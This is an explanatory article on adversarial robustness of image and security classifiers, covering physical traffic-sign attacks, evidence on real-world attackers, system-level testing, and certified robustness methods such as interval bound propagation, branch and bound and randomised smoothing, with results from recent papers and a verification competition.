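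In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results generalise. They reproduced three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from the camera, built each on two substitute models, and tried them on stop signs and speed-limit signs with four recent car models. Of the 30 combinations, 2 worked (6.67%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both worked in all three runs against stop-sign recognition in the same car, so one product can have a serious weakness even when the average success rate is low.

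Wang and colleagues think the low rate is partly due to memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it was visible for only one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each. Its chance of hiding the sign at all ten is only 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance overall. A test on single frames would therefore overstate the risk of hidden signs and understate the risk of false ones.

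But memory can't explain every failed attack, since the one car without it resisted them all and the car that was fooled had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so they provide little evidence about other conditions.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

There is little evidence that criminals compute gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently, so human experts had to review them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old evasion tricks.

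Attackers who know a field well can also succeed without a search algorithm. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on expertise. Real systems can be harder to probe than the detectors in a contest. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and its decisions aren't immediate, so an attacker gets slow and unclear feedback.

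Later work found much the same. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. Nasr and colleagues say that very few cases exist for production systems in general. Lists of "real-world" attacks can give a different impression because they include demonstrations. Raff and colleagues reviewed such cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and found that some were carried out by academics with no malicious purpose.

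The lack of recorded incidents is only moderate evidence of low risk. A successful attack may go unnoticed, and a company that notices a wrong answer often can't tell whether the attacker computed gradients or got lucky. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't prove their claim. The incentives may also be changing, since an attacker gained little from making a classifier mislabel a panda but could profit from making a shopping assistant recommend the wrong watch.

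### What to test on the file and what on the system

Testers should run white-box attacks, including AutoAttack and any adaptive attack, on the model file, where they can take thousands of steps without query limits. The results show what would happen if the weights became public, as Magika's did. The release threshold for the model itself should be based on these tests.

Tests on the whole system should use the real resizing, compression, filters and account rules. They should include transfer attacks made with both FGSM and PGD on several public models, and label-only attacks within the number of queries a determined customer could make. The testers should know how the system prepares its images, since an attacker can find out. If the product uses a camera, the tests should also include printed patches and signs, filmed from different distances. They should also cover simple tricks that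 need no gradient, because most attackers use them.

The system test should count harm, such as malware that reaches an inbox or a stop sign that never appears on the dashboard. An attack fails if a later filter corrects the wrong label. It may succeed even when the model labels its input correctly, if the resizing step has replaced the original image with a different one.

If the model file fails the test but the deployed system passes, the protection comes from the steps around the model. The team can find out which ones by switching them off one at a time in a test environment, and should repeat the system test whenever one of them changes. If the model file passes but the system fails, the cause may be the resizing step or input changes larger than ε, and more adversarial training at the same ε probably won't fix the problem.

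## Can any method show that no adversarial input exists?

Some methods can prove that no adversarial version of an input exists, but each proof covers only one input and one budget of permitted changes. The proof, called a certificate, shows that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, so it rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certificate.

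### Bounds from both sides

Stronger attacks lower a measured pass rate towards the true one, and better proofs raise certified accuracy towards it from below:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true pass rate} \;\le\; \text{pass rate under attack}.$$

Suppose a model still classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly after a strong attack, and a verification program proves that no attack within the budget can change the result for 400 of those. The true pass rate is then between 40% and 60%, so the model meets a 35% threshold and fails a 65% threshold. Whether it meets a 50% threshold depends on the 200 images that neither the attack nor the program has settled.

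Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true pass rate, accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the two can meet. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports 39.5% for both certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD, for a small CIFAR-10 network tested on 200 images at 2/255. The true pass rate on those images is therefore exactly 39.5%, and no future attack at 2/255 can lower it. Because of sampling error, the rate on new images could be anywhere from about 33% to 46%.

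### Passing ranges through the network

Formal verification computes which outputs are possible when every input value may vary within the budget. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2-0.5 .$$

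The model is right when the margin *m* is positive. On the clean input, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, the margin is 0.3.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $x_1$ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Range of $x_2$ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Range of $h_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Range of $h_2$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin according to IBP | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| True margin | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

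At ε = 0.05, the margin can't fall below 0.1, so the input has a certificate. At ε = 0.1, IBP's lower bound on the margin is negative, although the model classifies every input in that range correctly. IBP subtracts the highest $h_2$ from the lowest $h_1$, but these can't occur together, because one needs $x_1=0.7$ and the other $x_1=0.5$. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

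A tighter method keeps each neuron as a formula in the inputs. At ε = 0.1, neither neuron's sum can be negative, so the margin simplifies to $2x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.1. At ε = 0.12, the second neuron's sum can be slightly negative, so the program splits the problem into two cases. The margin is at least 0.06 if the sum is positive and at least 0.26 if it isn't, so the model is right in both. This splitting, known as branch and bound, can certify the input at any ε below 0.15, where real failures begin, while IBP alone can certify it only up to 0.075.

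Each neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases to check, so 50 such neurons could give about 10<sup>15</sup> cases. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size, and that verification programs fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

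Developers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. Adversarial training uses the loss at the attacked input, which can't exceed the worst-case loss, while interval bound propagation (IBP) uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The best recent methods combine the two. Surprisingly, IBP works better for training than tighter bounds do, which De Palma attributes to its smoother loss.

### Certified accuracy next to accuracy under attack

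In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two networks with the same seven-layer design. The first used adversarial training. The second used AD-CERT, which adds an IBP loss and trains the network to imitate the first.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
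| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

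"About 0" means that the program certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This is weak evidence, because zero out of ten is consistent with a certification rate of up to 26%. These networks may still be hard to fool, but nobody has proved it.

At 8/255, the true pass rate of the AD-CERT network on the test images is known to within one percentage point. The adversarially trained network is probably more robust, but there is no proof of it. On MNIST, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy is higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack, so the AD-CERT network is provably more robust on those images, regardless of future attacks.

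On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from a specialised design called SortNet. The top model on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. A team that required 45% certified accuracy at this budget would reject every network that Melis and colleagues compared.

Progress at this budget has been slow. Plain IBP training reaches 35.28%, about half a point less than AD-CERT. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods equally carefully and concluded that performance at larger budgets had stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test set. When they tuned on separate data, the results were worse in every comparison. The proofs for the test images remain valid, but the published percentages are higher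 than one should expect on new images.

### What the verification competition shows

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 programs that check whether a property holds for a given network. For each question, a program must give a proof or a counterexample before time runs out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track.

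A network's size is a poor guide to whether verification will work. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, though some of them let only one pixel change. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, where every pixel could change by 1/255, it settled 123 of 200. The α,β-CROWN team proposed those 200 questions and left out the easiest images.

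Time is often the main obstacle. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks tested at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The standard one had 66.04% certified accuracy and timed out on 6.58% of images. A wider one had 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, and those timeouts alone took almost 400 hours of computing. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network's pass rate would be 74.61% and the standard one's 72.62%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

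Verification programs also have bugs. In the competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum gave 58 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no known errors. Some errors would go unnoticed, because the organisers can reject a false proof only if they have a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That may be a real advance, but a faulty program that always answered "robust" would get the same score, because the α,β-CROWN team had left out the images on which PGD found adversarial examples. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs that can be checked.

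These programs can also find failures that PGD misses. One set of 60 artificial questions includes adversarial examples designed to be hard for PGD to find. A deliberately basic entrant that searches with PGD found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike formal verification, which has to analyse the network's weights, randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works with networks of any size or design. It adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

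Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with an L2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The runner-up's probability can't exceed $1-p_A$, and putting that in its place gives the common short form, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64, which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If the tester also knows that the runner-up gets at most 4% of the votes, the two-sided formula gives 0.76.

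The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, a change δ lowers the winner's share to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.5 could lower it from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. A change of size 0.64 could lower it to 50%.

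This certificate is statistical, because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of those copies get the winning label, the certified radius is 0.63, but the same 90% share of only 1,000 copies gives a radius of 0.56. Each image has up to a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates.

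The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies of an image, while a real product uses a limited number and abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain more often, even with changes inside the certified radius.

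More noise can give a larger certified radius but makes the image harder to recognise. In these early results on ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

An L2 radius also provides little assurance at the L-infinity budgets used in most PGD tests. A radius of 0.64 covers any change of up to 2.9 brightness levels per value in a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.4 levels in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, less than the smallest possible change of one level.

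### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the changes its threat model allows, not to a sticker on a road sign or an attack on the resizing step. Verification can handle other kinds of change if someone can write them as ranges. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves or turns slightly. The best programs settled 99 of the 100 problems, though the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

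Text is harder to verify. In another set, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a tiny network classifies the lists. The programs check every point in a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. A proof covers only the tiny network, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

The proof may also not hold exactly for the deployed product. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a decision boundary can change with the software that runs the network. Storing the weights in fewer bits creates a different network, which needs new proofs. Retraining also requires new proofs, since the ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained with different random seeds varied greatly in certified accuracy.

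### Does anyone require certificates before release?

Published examples of a company or regulator requiring a minimum certified accuracy are hard to find, and the closest is from aviation. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) describe how manufacturers must show an authority that a product meets its requirements before it enters service. The industry calls this approval "certification", but it doesn't necessarily involve a mathematical proof. They argue that attacks alone can't support such approval because they don't give clear enough evidence of safety.

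Collins Aerospace contributed questions to the competition for this reason. Its networks have at most 262,000 parameters and estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some questions concern whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and others whether it moves in the right direction. Seven programs settled all 62 questions. This shows that proof is practical for some small networks in a safety-critical industry, but not that an authority requires it for approval.

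A team with a network of that kind could use both bounds in its release rule. The model passes if its certified accuracy meets the threshold and fails if an attack lowers its pass rate below the threshold. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, the team can allow more computing time, retrain the model to be easier to verify, or count every unsettled input as a failure. At 8/255, the last option would reject almost every large image classifier in use today.
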